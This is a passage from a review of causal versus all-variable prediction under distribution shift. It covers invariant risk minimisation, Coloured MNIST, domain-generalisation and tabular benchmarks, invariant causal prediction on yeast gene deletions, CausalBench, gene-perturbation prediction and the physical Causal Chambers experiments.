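In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) try to learn from other agents' interventions without being told what the interventions were. They assume that each change affects few mechanisms, and propose judging a causal graph by how quickly a model built on it adapts to the change. Suppose rain causes people to open umbrellas, and the weather becomes wetter. A model with an arrow from rain to umbrellas only has to relearn how often it rains.

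If each variable has N possible values, the correct model must relearn N − 1 probabilities after a change in the cause, and the reversed model must relearn N² − 1. With N = 10, that is 9 probabilities versus 99. In 10,000 simulated changes of this kind, the correct model usually adapted faster. The difference was largest during the first 10 to 20 new examples, and both models eventually performed equally well.

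This test makes robustness evidence for a model. If each model predicts every new record before learning from it, its log scores sum to the log-likelihood of the new data under that model and its learning rule. Bengio and colleagues assign a probability to each direction and adjust it according to these scores, much as Bayes' rule would. For example, if the new records were 20 times more probable under one model, Bayes' rule would raise that model's probability from 50% to about 95%. The causal model becomes more probable because it predicts actual changes well, so its prior probability need not be raised to account for changes that might occur.

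Fast adaptation is not a reliable sign of the right causal direction, though. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues, 2020) shows that adaptation speed depends mainly on how far the parameters have to move. When the intervention changes the cause, the squared distance is at least K times larger for the reversed model, where K is the number of values each variable can take. When the intervention sets the effect independently of the cause, either model's parameters may have less far to move.

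In Le Priol and colleagues' simulations with K = 20, the reversed model consistently adapted faster after interventions on the effect. The causal model still adapted faster on average over an equal mix of interventions on cause and effect, because its lead after interventions on the cause was larger. The simulations drew probabilities the same way as the 2019 experiments. Le Priol and colleagues found that this procedure makes the effect's distribution more even than the cause's, so undisturbed data already contain a clue to the causal direction. When they removed this asymmetry, the causal model had only a slight advantage after interventions on the cause, and neither model was consistently faster after interventions on the effect.

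The failure seems to come from how the models learn, since the change can still be described briefly in causal terms. When somebody sets the effect from outside, the causal model needs only 19 new probabilities and a record that the old mechanism no longer applies. The learners in these simulations couldn't record that, so they had to relearn the effect's distribution separately for each of the cause's 20 values, which takes 380 probabilities. Le Priol and colleagues suggest that better algorithms might infer which intervention took place.

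A later comparison, *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022), found that causal models adapted only slightly faster than other structured models. Much of the speed may therefore come from having some structure, even if its causal arrows are wrong. But the causal models concentrated their updates on the parts that represented the changed mechanisms, and they overfitted less as training on the new data continued.

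## Tests on shifts between places, groups and image collections

Causal predictors do better under some shifts and worse under others, so their usefulness depends on which shifts occur in practice. Researchers have studied this by training predictors on existing data from several regimes, such as hospitals, racial groups or photo collections, and measuring accuracy on a regime they held back. In most of these tests, neither causal predictors nor methods that search for invariant features beat ordinary training on all variables. Critics reply that the tests rarely include the kind of shift that would harm a predictor that uses every variable.

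### Invariant risk minimisation

Many of the tests use images, where a learner can't pick the direct causes from a list of recorded variables because a single pixel means little on its own. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for such data in 2019. IRM trains a neural network to compute features from the pixels for which the same final predictor is best in every training regime. Features whose relation to the label varies between regimes don't meet this criterion, because the best way to use them varies too.

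It is hard to check directly whether a predictor is the best one in every regime, so the practical version adds a penalty to the training error. For each regime, the method calculates how fast the error would change if all the forecasts were multiplied by a number slightly above or below 1. The penalty is the square of that rate times a constant λ. If the forecasts already make the best use of their features, rescaling them slightly can't reduce the error, so the penalty is zero.

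The hospital model shows why this can favour causes. In Arjovsky and colleagues' version, the cause C and the noise e both have variance σ², which differs between regimes, while the noise in E always has variance 1. For the forecast aC + bE, the rate of change is twice

[(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1)]σ² + b²

If two hospitals have different values of σ², this expression can be zero in both only if the part in square brackets and b² are both zero, which means b = 0 and a is 0 or 1. Forecasting 0 gives a larger error than forecasting C, so a learner with a large λ ends up with the causal predictor. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from hospitals with σ² = 1 and σ² = 4 would put a weight of about 0.71 on E.

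### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on an altered version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then switched a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green so that colour matched the label on 80% of the images in one training regime, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test regime. Colour is therefore an effect of the label, like temperature in the hospital model, and the test regime is an intervention on the mechanism that produces colour.

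| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy at test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

The model from ordinary training scored far below chance at test because it relied mainly on colour. IRM came within about six percentage points of the colour-blind model, although its training did not specify that colour was the unstable feature.

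The size of the shift matters a great deal here. A predictor that uses only colour is right whenever colour and label match, so it beats the best colour-blind predictor if they match on more than 75% of the images. The average match in training was 85%. If it had fallen to 76% at test instead of 10%, the colour-only predictor would still have done better.

### Where the method breaks down

IRM's early success did not carry over well to harder problems. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model in which some features keep a fixed relation to the label and others, the unstable features, change with the regime. In the linear case, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more training regimes than unstable features, and otherwise relies on the unstable features.

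Suppose two clues to the label are unstable. In the first regime their strengths are 1 and 2, and in the second they are 2 and 1. Their sum has a strength of 3 in both regimes, so it looks stable. In a third regime where both clues have a strength of 1, the sum has a strength of 2, which shows that it is unstable too. With ten unstable clues, a learner would need eleven regimes. Photographs can differ in far more than ten ways, and few datasets have that many regimes.

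The nonlinear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some predictors come very close to satisfying the IRM objective and behave almost exactly like the ideal invariant predictor on the training data, but behave like ordinarily trained predictors on data that differ enough from it. If the unstable relations reverse, these predictors' accuracy falls almost to zero. Several methods that other researchers had proposed as improvements on IRM have the same problems.

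The choice of Coloured MNIST as the example may also have favoured IRM. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) tried variants in which colour is the stable clue and the digit's shape is not, and the practical version of IRM failed more visibly on them.

Adding the right regime to the training data can help more than changing the objective. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) compared the effects of adding two different regimes to Coloured MNIST. Adding one in which colour still usually matched the label, but less often, left accuracy in the worst regime far below the median. Adding one in which colour usually indicated the wrong label brought accuracy in the worst regime much closer to the median.

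More training data can also narrow the gap between ordinary training and methods such as IRM or a colour-blind model. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports results on a version of Coloured MNIST. With 500 training images, accuracy in the new regime was 69% for ordinary training, 72% for IRM and 82% for the colour-blind model. With 2,000 images, it was 90%, 91% and 93%, so IRM's advantage over ordinary training fell from three points to one.

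### Comparisons across image collections

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ordinary training with eight methods designed for new regimes, including IRM. Their test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, including PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and Terra Incognita, which has wildlife pictures from cameras at different locations. They held out each regime in turn and trained 45,900 networks in total.

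Ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 67.0% over the seven datasets, compared with 66.0% for IRM and 67.2% for the best method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the strong result for ordinary training to a larger network, careful tuning and training on randomly altered copies of the images. Earlier papers had often compared their new methods with weaker versions of ordinary training.

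They also found that results depended on how they selected a model from the 20 versions of each method, which they had trained with different settings. On Coloured MNIST, selecting by accuracy on the training regimes gave an average accuracy on the held-out regimes of 52.0% for ordinary training and 51.8% for IRM. Selecting by accuracy on the test regime itself gave 58.5% and 70.2%. IRM could therefore find a better predictor, but identifying it required labelled data from the new regime. Training accuracy is a poor guide here because using colour raises it.

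These two studies are from 2020, and later work has mostly confirmed them. Vuong and colleagues reported in 2025 that invariance methods still did not consistently beat ordinary training in fair comparisons. The large improvements came from combining many networks or averaging their weights, and neither is designed to separate causes from effects. The WILDS benchmark added ten datasets with natural shifts, such as tissue images from different hospitals. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that large performance gaps persisted on these datasets even for methods that had excelled on synthetic tasks.

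Results are quite different when an obvious clue changes a lot. In Waterbirds, for example, a picture's background usually indicates the type of bird in training but is misleading in the test images. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports a method that beats ordinary training by 38.9 percentage points on Waterbirds and 6.6 on Coloured MNIST, with the advantage of some unlabelled images from the new regime. Most other methods compared there did poorly, and some did worse than ordinary training. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* offers the general explanation that corrective methods work when the misleading signal is simple and shifts strongly, but do poorly when shifts are subtle and involve many features, as in most of DomainBed.

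Misleading correlations also affect large general-purpose models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images, using cases designed to expose this problem, and the best model scored 37.9%.

Image benchmarks are also an awkward test of causal prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that in most image datasets, a person labelled each picture after looking at it, so the pixels are causes of the label. The process that links them is much the same in every regime. Ordinary training on all the pixels is therefore a form of causal prediction, and its success is little evidence of whether a learner should use effects of the target. Coloured MNIST is an exception because its designers added the colour after fixing the label.

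### Sixteen prediction tasks with records about people

Nastl and Hardt made a more direct comparison. They used tables whose columns have plain meanings, such as education or blood pressure, so they could look up existing research on each one. Their 16 tasks include predicting who has diabetes, who votes, who is unemployed and who dies in hospital.

They sorted the features of each task into overlapping groups. A causal feature almost certainly affects the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. The arguably causal group contains these features, others that the target may also affect in return, and others that plausibly but not certainly affect the target. They classed a feature as anti-causal only if the target almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue. The diabetes task, in which the regimes are racial groups, has 25 features:

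| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | education, sex, former smoking, marital status |
| Arguably causal only | 13 | obesity, diet, exercise, alcohol, current smoking |
| Anti-causal | 6 | high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, stroke |

Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but it is only arguably causal because insulin treatment can also make people gain weight. Health insurance is anti-causal because the cost of treating diabetes encourages people to get insured.

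Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model on each group of features, including ensembles of decision trees, neural networks and methods designed to be robust to shifts. They added IRM and four other causally motivated methods on the eight tasks with enough training regimes. They tuned every method over 50 trials and chose the version with the best accuracy on held-out records from the training regimes. The main results involved about 42,000 trained models.

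Models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training regimes and the new regime on all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features came next, and those with the causal features came last. The differences varied a lot in size between tasks, as the approximate ranges for two of them show. Each range covers the different groups of features and a rule that always predicts the same label.

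| | Diabetes | Income |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 25 | 23 |
| Arguably causal features | 17 | 15 |
| Causal features | 4 | 4 |
| Anti-causal features | 6 | 3 |
| Accuracy in training regimes | 87.2–87.8% | 70–80% |
| Accuracy in the new regime | 82.5–83.5% | 60–80% |

For diabetes, predicting that nobody has the disease came within about one percentage point of the best model, so a model can score best on this task without being much more useful. For income, the choice of features made a large difference. Nastl and Hardt reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, however rare it is.

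The causal models were no more stable than the all-variable models, so they did not offer the stability for which supporters of causal prediction might accept lower accuracy. On seven tasks, the accuracy of the all-variable models fell significantly less between the training regimes and the new one. The causal models had the smaller fall only on hospital mortality, where they predicted the most common outcome for everyone. They came close to doing this on seven of the 16 tasks. Where they learned almost nothing from their inputs, the results can't show whether causal mechanisms are stable.

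The results for anti-causal features are the most relevant to the dispute, because these features correspond to E. In the five tasks that had them, anti-causal features alone predicted no better than the constant rule in the training regimes, and on two of those tasks they did extremely badly in the new regime. But adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new regime on all five tasks. A feature can thus predict poorly alone and still correct some of the errors of a model that uses only causal features.

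Causally motivated methods did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Programs that search for causes automatically usually found none. When one did report causes of unemployment, it listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly a result of unemployment.

### Whether the labels captured the direct causes

The worst-case theorem applies to a predictor that uses all the direct causes, but experts may have missed some. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge this risk, since they deliberately kept the causal group small. In two tasks about intensive care, they labelled only 5 of 7,491 features as causal, and those five are very unlikely to include everything that determines whether a patient dies.

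The arguably causal group is a better approximation, and its results were closer to those of the full set. On 15 of the 16 tasks, accuracy fell by about the same amount with this group as with all the features. Much of the causal models' disadvantage may therefore come from leaving out causes, and a smaller part from leaving out effects. The five tasks with anti-causal features show that effects also helped, but they can't show how much an effect would add to a complete set of causes.

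Nastl and Hardt tried to rule out labelling errors by removing the causal features one at a time and by testing 500 random subsets of the features for each task. Only a few subsets, all in one task, did significantly better than the full set in the new regime. This makes small labelling errors less of a concern. But 25 features have about 34 million subsets, so 500 random ones will almost certainly not include the exact set of direct causes. The subsets also cannot include unrecorded causes, which Reddy and colleagues give as the main reason that all-variable predictors succeed.

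The exceptions came from ASSISTments, a task of predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. Accuracy in the new regime improved when the model's inputs left out the skill the question tested. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the improvement doesn't support the case for causal models. Nastl and Hardt could not explain it.

Anyone who wants to use a causal predictor has the same problem. If experts with access to published research can't identify a set of causes that predicts well in new regimes, a hospital or bank probably can't either. The reply is therefore a better defense of the theorem than of the advice to use only causes.

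### Whether the benchmarks contain the relevant shifts

A more serious reply is that the shifts in the benchmarks aren't strong enough to make the causal predictor better. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, it does better only when the shift is strong. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, propose a way to check whether a benchmark includes such a shift. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training regimes are also more accurate in new ones, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen and colleagues prove that this pattern should not appear if a benchmark tests whether models rely on unstable correlations.

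The table illustrates this idea with three of the hospital model's earlier mixtures, C + w(E − C), which put different weights w on temperature. It gives their errors in training and in two new regimes. In one regime the thermometers read 0.5 too high, and in the other a fault reverses the readings, so that E = −Y + h.

| Weight on E | Error in training | Thermometers 0.5 too high | Readings reversed |
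|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/4 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 1.88 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 3.50 |

With the small offset, predictors that score better in training also score better afterwards, so a researcher would see accuracy on the line and conclude that using E is harmless. With the reversal, the three predictors rank in the opposite order. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states the condition similarly: non-causal correlations must reverse or become sufficiently weak in the new regime.

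Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found that most leading benchmarks show accuracy on the line. They conclude that these benchmarks can't measure how well a method copes with unstable correlations, and that ordinary training's success on them is not evidence that it copes well.

That conclusion is right about the effects of a reversal, but it doesn't establish how often reversals happen. If most shifts between states or hospitals don't reverse correlations, a benchmark without reversals is a fair sample of such shifts. Keeping only the benchmarks on which ordinary training can fail would exaggerate the danger for someone predicting incomes in another state. Nastl and Hardt's results are informative about that more ordinary problem, regardless of which benchmark is better for testing robustness.

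### Groups for whom better models do worse

An average over a whole regime can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several hundred to several thousand models per dataset. They then searched the new regime for groups of examples on which models with higher accuracy in the training regime did worse.

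They found large groups of this kind. For detecting any abnormality in a chest X-ray, the correlation across models between accuracy in the training hospitals and accuracy in the new one was 0.86, but it was −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 new images. In Terra Incognita, the correlation was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 images, about 16% of the total. The images outside this subset tended to resemble the training data, with the animal in the centre in daylight, whereas those in the subset had hidden animals or were taken in infrared.

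Three quarters of the images can show one trend while the whole set shows the opposite. If a better model gains 20 percentage points on 23% of the images and loses one point on the other 77%, its overall accuracy still rises by almost four points. The correlation measures how consistently models follow a trend, not how much accuracy they gain or lose, so a negative value may reflect small losses.

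Several checks suggest that the groups are real, rather than artifacts of a search that looked for subsets with this property. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues chose the subsets with one set of models and measured the correlations with others. Random subsets of the same size kept a strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most difficult images had a weak one. The size of the affected group also varied between datasets, from about 6% of the new images in PACS to over 75% for the X-rays.

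The cause of the pattern is less clear. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, had already found, without searching for subsets, cases where better accuracy in training went with worse accuracy in a new regime. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can produce the same pattern. A negative correlation is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that models are using effects of the target. None of these three studies shows that a causal predictor would have done better on the affected groups.

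The finding still matters for Bengio's argument, because a system meant to prevent serious harm can't be judged by its average accuracy. In the X-ray tests, models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining. If a change in policy sent more of these patients to the hospital, the model with the best benchmark score could be the wrong choice.

### Shifts that people caused

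Most of the regimes in these tests differ in population, place or equipment. Nobody altered the cholesterol readings in the diabetes data or the animal images in Terra Incognita to change a prediction. The results therefore support using all the variables when a predictor moves to another population of the same general kind. They are much weaker evidence about what happens once people or AI systems start to act on the variables, because those actions can target exactly the features the predictor relies on.

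A few cases do involve human actions. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, and the model relied on the tube. Suppose 80 of every 100 collapsed lungs in the records had a tube. A model that relied only on tubes would detect those 80 but miss every patient not yet diagnosed.

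The tube is an effect of the disease because the disease leads a doctor to insert it. The correlation failed because the hospital wanted to use the forecast before the doctors had acted, not because anyone was trying to mislead the model. A trace of a human decision in a records system can therefore look like an excellent predictor, but it doesn't exist yet when someone needs a prediction to make that decision.

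Nastl and Hardt mention two similar tasks in which other researchers' work suggests that causal methods may help. The first is to use hospital data to predict deaths from pneumonia among people outside hospital. Treatment affects who dies in hospital, so the patterns there may not apply to untreated people. The second is to predict hospital deaths after a change in the computer system that stores the records. Such a change can alter many features at once without changing anyone's health, much like the broken thermometers in the hospital model.

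The final version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends that future benchmarks use data from natural interventions, such as a pandemic. These data would contain larger changes than most existing datasets, but a pandemic also changes how people behave, what treatments they get and who goes to hospital. If the mechanism that produces the target changes too, a causal predictor may also fail. To find out which mechanism caused a failure, researchers need to know what changed, and they can be sure of that only if they make the change themselves.

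## Tests in which the experimenters intervened

Biologists can switch off one gene in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. They know which mechanism they altered, and they can hide some of the results to see whether a method predicts them. Such experiments are the most direct test of the claim that causal models stay accurate when someone intervenes. A causal method did well in early tests on yeast, but later tests on human cells were less favourable. Causal methods can fail for several reasons, only some of which are evidence against causal models themselves.

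### Searching for invariant sets

Invariant causal prediction, the method that reported C in the three-regime hospital example, names only the variables that all the invariant sets of inputs share. Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation*, illustrate the search with a model of the same shape as the hospital's, X₂ → Y → X₁:

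Y = X₂ + noise

X₁ = 2Y + noise

The noise in Y always has variance 1. X₂ and the noise in X₁ each have variance 1 in the first regime and 4 in the second.

| Inputs | Best weights, first regime | Best weights, second regime | Error, first regime | Error, second regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 2 | 5 |
| X₁ | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| X₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

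Only X₂ has the same weight and error in both regimes, so the method reports X₂, even though the pair predicts Y more accurately than X₂ alone in each regime.

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) explains why the method rarely identifies a false cause. Since the true set of direct causes is invariant, a test with a 1% error rate rejects it at most 1% of the time. Whenever the test does not reject the true set, any variable shared by all the unrejected sets must be a direct cause. The user doesn't need to know which variables the experimenters changed, only that they did not intervene on the target.

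Peters and colleagues compared the method with six alternatives on 100 kinds of simulated linear system. The method kept its rate of false causes to the intended 5%, while the alternatives' rates reached 40% or more, but it often missed true causes. It was best at finding the exact set of direct causes in 23 of the 100 settings, while a method that relies on noise not being normally distributed was best in 54.

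### Gene deletions in yeast

Peters and colleagues then tried the method on measurements of 6,170 yeast genes. The data contained 160 samples of normal yeast and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They treated the normal samples as one regime and the deletion strains as the other. To predict the effect of a deletion, they used the normal yeast and about two thirds of the strains, leaving out the block that contained that deletion, so every prediction was for an intervention absent from the data used to make it. There are too many possible combinations of genes to test them all, so for each target they first picked ten candidate causes by regression and then tested sets of up to three.

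A prediction counted as correct if deleting the supposed cause pushed the target's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its range in normal yeast. About 9.2% of all gene pairs met this standard. The method made eight predictions that Peters and colleagues could check, so they took the eight highest-ranked predictions from each of the other methods.

| Method | Predictions that held, out of 8 |
|---|---|
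| Invariant causal prediction | 6 |
| GIES, a search for the best causal graph, using all the data | 2 |
| IDA, causal estimates from normal yeast alone | 2 |
| Correlation in all the data | 2 |
| Correlation in normal yeast alone | 1 |
| Random guessing, on average | 0.7 |

If the guesses were independent, six or more would be correct by chance about once in 70,000 trials. But two of the methods that did little better than guessing are also causal, so the advantage came from searching for invariance, not from drawing a causal graph as such.

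The method also made only eight predictions, out of about 9.1 million pairs of a deleted gene and a possible target. Some 840,000 of those pairs meet the standard. Many of these effects must pass through other genes, and the method is meant to find direct causes, but eight is still very few. When Peters and colleagues relaxed their requirement that the model fit the data well, they got 21 predictions, of which only nine held.

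Meinshausen and colleagues repeated the trial with a stricter standard, which requires both genes' activity to fall outside the range seen in all the other samples. About 0.1% of pairs meet it, so 25 random guesses would include 0.03 successes on average. Seven of the method's first 20 predictions met the standard, including the first four. They also describe two genes whose activity was highly correlated in normal yeast. Deleting one left the other's activity well within its usual range.

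These trials also avoid the circular reasoning that Jørgensen and colleagues warn about, in which a researcher accepts an action as the intended intervention only if the outcome fits the model. Peters and colleagues counted a deletion as successful if the deleted gene's own activity was extreme, so they didn't need to look at the predicted target. This test ruled out 38 of the 1,479 deletions.

### Knocking down genes in human cells

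*CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) built a much larger test from experiments on two lines of human cells. The experimenters had knocked down 622 genes in one line and 383 in the other, meaning that they reduced each gene's activity without removing it. Each line had about 163,000 cells, of which roughly 11,000 were undisturbed. Some methods used only the undisturbed cells, while others used all the cells and a record of which gene the experimenters had targeted in each disturbed cell. Every method had to return a list of causal arrows between genes.

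Nobody knows the true graph, so Chevalley and colleagues scored the lists in two main ways. For each predicted arrow, they measured how far the distribution of the second gene's activity moved when experimenters knocked down the first, and averaged these distances. For pairs of genes with no predicted path between them, they calculated how often knocking down one still had a significant effect on the other.

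The methods that used interventions did no better overall than those that didn't, although interventions should in theory help a great deal because they distinguish graphs that undisturbed data cannot. GIES, a version of the older search method GES adapted to use interventions, ranked below GES in both cell lines. GRNBoost, which simply predicts each gene from the others with decision trees, came first in one line and second in the other. However, DCDI-G, which fits a causal graph to interventions, came second in one line and third in the other.

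Part of the problem was that most of the causal methods couldn't handle all the genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues divided the genes into groups and ran the methods on each group. A gene outside a group could then be a hidden common cause of genes inside it, and several of the methods assume that there are no hidden common causes.

*The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023) describes an open contest that followed. Mean Difference, one of the top performers, draws an arrow from a gene to the genes whose average activity changes most when experimenters knock that gene down. It does this without fitting a causal graph.

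Mean Difference can do this because, unlike in the yeast trials, the cells that Chevalley and colleagues set aside for scoring (a fifth of the total) came from the same knock-downs as the training cells. A method with access to the interventions could therefore score well by recording what each one did, without predicting the effect of a new one. The poor results of the other methods are more surprising as a result, since the effects they needed to find were already in their training data. For the same reason, CausalBench isn't a direct test of whether causal models predict the effects of new interventions.

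### Predicting perturbations nobody has tried

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested how well seven deep learning models predicted the effects of new interventions. Five of the models were foundation models, which are large networks first trained on the gene activity of millions of cells.

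In one experiment, biologists raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs of genes together. The models were trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the remaining pairs. The simplest alternative is a rule that adds the two single-gene effects on a logarithmic scale. If raising one gene's activity increases a third gene's activity by 1 on this scale, and raising another's increases it by 0.5, the rule predicts an increase of 1.5 for the pair. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this rule.

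The rule does well partly because a pair's effect rarely differs from the sum. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues detected a difference in only about 4% of cases. None of the models they tested was better at predicting which cases these would be than a baseline that always predicts no change at all.

The additive rule doesn't count against causal models, however. In a linear causal model where each perturbation shifts one gene by a fixed amount, the effects of two perturbations also add up, so the model would make the same prediction as the rule, though the rule can be applied without the graph. The seven deep models also aren't built from separate mechanisms, one per gene, so their errors are little evidence about how well a correct causal model would predict.

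In a second test, the models predicted the effects of perturbing single genes that had not been perturbed in their training data. None of the deep models consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a forecast that gave every new perturbation the average outcome of the old ones. Gene representations that the foundation models had learned from ordinary cells helped only slightly. The only approach that consistently outperformed the others was a linear model that had learned about the perturbations from knock-downs in a separate experiment, which used a different cell line in two of the three tests.

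This agrees with the theory that data collected without intervening cannot settle what interventions will do, however many cells a model is trained on. But the best-performing model used results from another experiment in which researchers had already knocked down each of those genes, so it was not predicting the effects of untried interventions.

Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also report, in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, that a simple baseline outperformed the leading deep models. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports that a method without a neural network matched or beat deep models on four datasets in a related task, predicting how new groups of cells respond to a familiar stimulus.

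Other results are more encouraging. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* describes a model that learns from many kinds of perturbation experiments. Adding the model's predicted perturbations to the real data helped methods from the CausalBench contest produce better causal networks. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, describes the dispute over foundation models as unsettled, because several newer comparisons have found that these models outperform simple baselines on some measures.

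### Whether the true causal model would help

One possible explanation for these failures is that even the true causal model would not predict better. Nobody can check this in cells, because nobody knows the true model. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, built two devices where they could check it. One is a tunnel with coloured lamps, rotating polarising filters and light sensors, and the other is a wind tunnel with fans, a hatch and barometers. A computer can set most of the variables, and randomised experiments confirmed the causal graph of each device.

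In one test, Gamella and colleagues predicted a sensor's infrared reading, whose direct causes include the brightness settings of the red, green and blue lamps. They fitted linear regressions, each with different inputs, to 100 measurements, then intervened on the lamps, the sensor settings and the angle of a filter. The regression on the three brightness settings had the most stable error. Adding readings from other sensors reduced the error on data without interventions but made predictions worse when an intervention affected those readings. For example, changing the settings of a visible-light sensor can alter its readings without altering the infrared light.

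This is the same trade-off as between C and (C + E)/2 in the hospital model. The extra inputs here are other effects of the same lamps rather than effects of the target, but they caused the same kind of problem.

In another test, a neural network had to infer a cause from its effect, using the air pressure to estimate how far the hatch was open. A small change in how the barometer took its measurements made the network fail.

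So the true causes can give more reliable predictions in a real physical system, and the first explanation is wrong at least there. The light tunnel was a favourable case, though, because Gamella and colleagues had recorded the main causes, the relationship was close to linear, and many of their interventions acted on variables other than the direct causes. In cells, genes regulate one another in loops, which most of the methods in CausalBench cannot represent, so even the best model of the kind they search for might predict poorly.

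### Whether methods can learn it from the data

A second explanation is that the true model would help, but existing methods can't find it. The chambers provide some evidence for this, because Gamella and colleagues could compare each method's answer with the known graph. Two methods, one of which used interventions, found the strong linear effects of the lamps on the sensors. As their assumptions imply, they had trouble with the filters, whose effect is not linear, and with some small extra lamps, whose effect is weak.

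A method for analysing measurements taken over time did about as well as random guessing on data from the wind tunnel, even though it was designed for that kind of data. Simulations can hide such problems. When Gamella and colleagues used a program to try to rediscover the law that governs light passing through two polarising filters, it succeeded on every run with simulated data, but with real measurements its answer depended on its random starting point.

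*Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026) is the most informative recent comparison for genes. It extends CausalBench with simulated cells whose true network is known. The table gives scores for networks of ten genes. A perfect network would score 1, and false arrows lower the score more than missing ones do.

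| Method | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AVICI | a neural network that has practised on simulated causal systems | 0.92 |
| DCDI | fits a causal graph and its mechanisms together | 0.90 |
| Mean Difference | compares average activity with and without each knock-down | 0.80 |
| GIES | adds and removes arrows one at a time | 0.76 |
| GRNBoost2 | predicts each gene from the others, ignoring interventions | 0.53 |

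Here the methods that use interventions clearly beat the one that doesn't, as theory predicts, but their advantage shrank as the simulations became more realistic. In networks of 40 genes, GIES fell to 0.30, and DCDI couldn't finish within two days on more than 50 genes. Sprengel and Velten also imitated the measurement noise of real experiments, which detect only some of the molecules in a cell and record many false zeros. With this noise added, AVICI and DCDI lost much of their accuracy, and Mean Difference did best on the networks of 40 genes.

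On real data from melanoma cells, Mean Difference again tended to score highest. With all 221 usable genes, any two methods' networks shared at most 4.8% of the arrows that appeared in either, so at most one of the networks can be close to the truth.

The second explanation therefore has the best support. The same methods succeed when the data are clean and the network is small, and fail as noise and network size increase. This explanation may be incomplete, because the simulated networks had no feedback loops or hidden causes, and real cells probably have both.

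### What the scores reward

A method may also find good causal arrows without this showing in its score. Suppose gene A affects gene B, which affects gene C, and C's activity is half of B's plus noise. Knocking down A lowers B by 4 and therefore C by 2. Knocking down B directly lowers B by only 3 and therefore C by 1.5.

| Predicted arrows | Average shift | Pairs with no predicted path that show an effect |
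|---|---|---|
| A → B and B → C (correct) | 2.75 | 0 of 3 |
| A → B and A → C (wrong) | 3 | 1 of 4 |

The wrong network does better on CausalBench's first score, the average shift, because an indirect effect can be larger than a direct one. The second score reveals the mistake only because the wrong network has no path from B to C. Mean Difference ranks arrows by almost the same quantity that the first score measures, which helps explain why it does so well on real data. Sprengel and Velten confirm that in simulations it reports indirect effects as direct ones.

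Comparing predictions with published databases of gene interactions can make correct predictions look wrong. Of the 10,679 strong effects that Meinshausen and colleagues identified in yeast, only 327 matched an interaction in the database they used. That is well above the 128 expected by chance, but a method that predicted every strong effect would still appear wrong about 97% of them.

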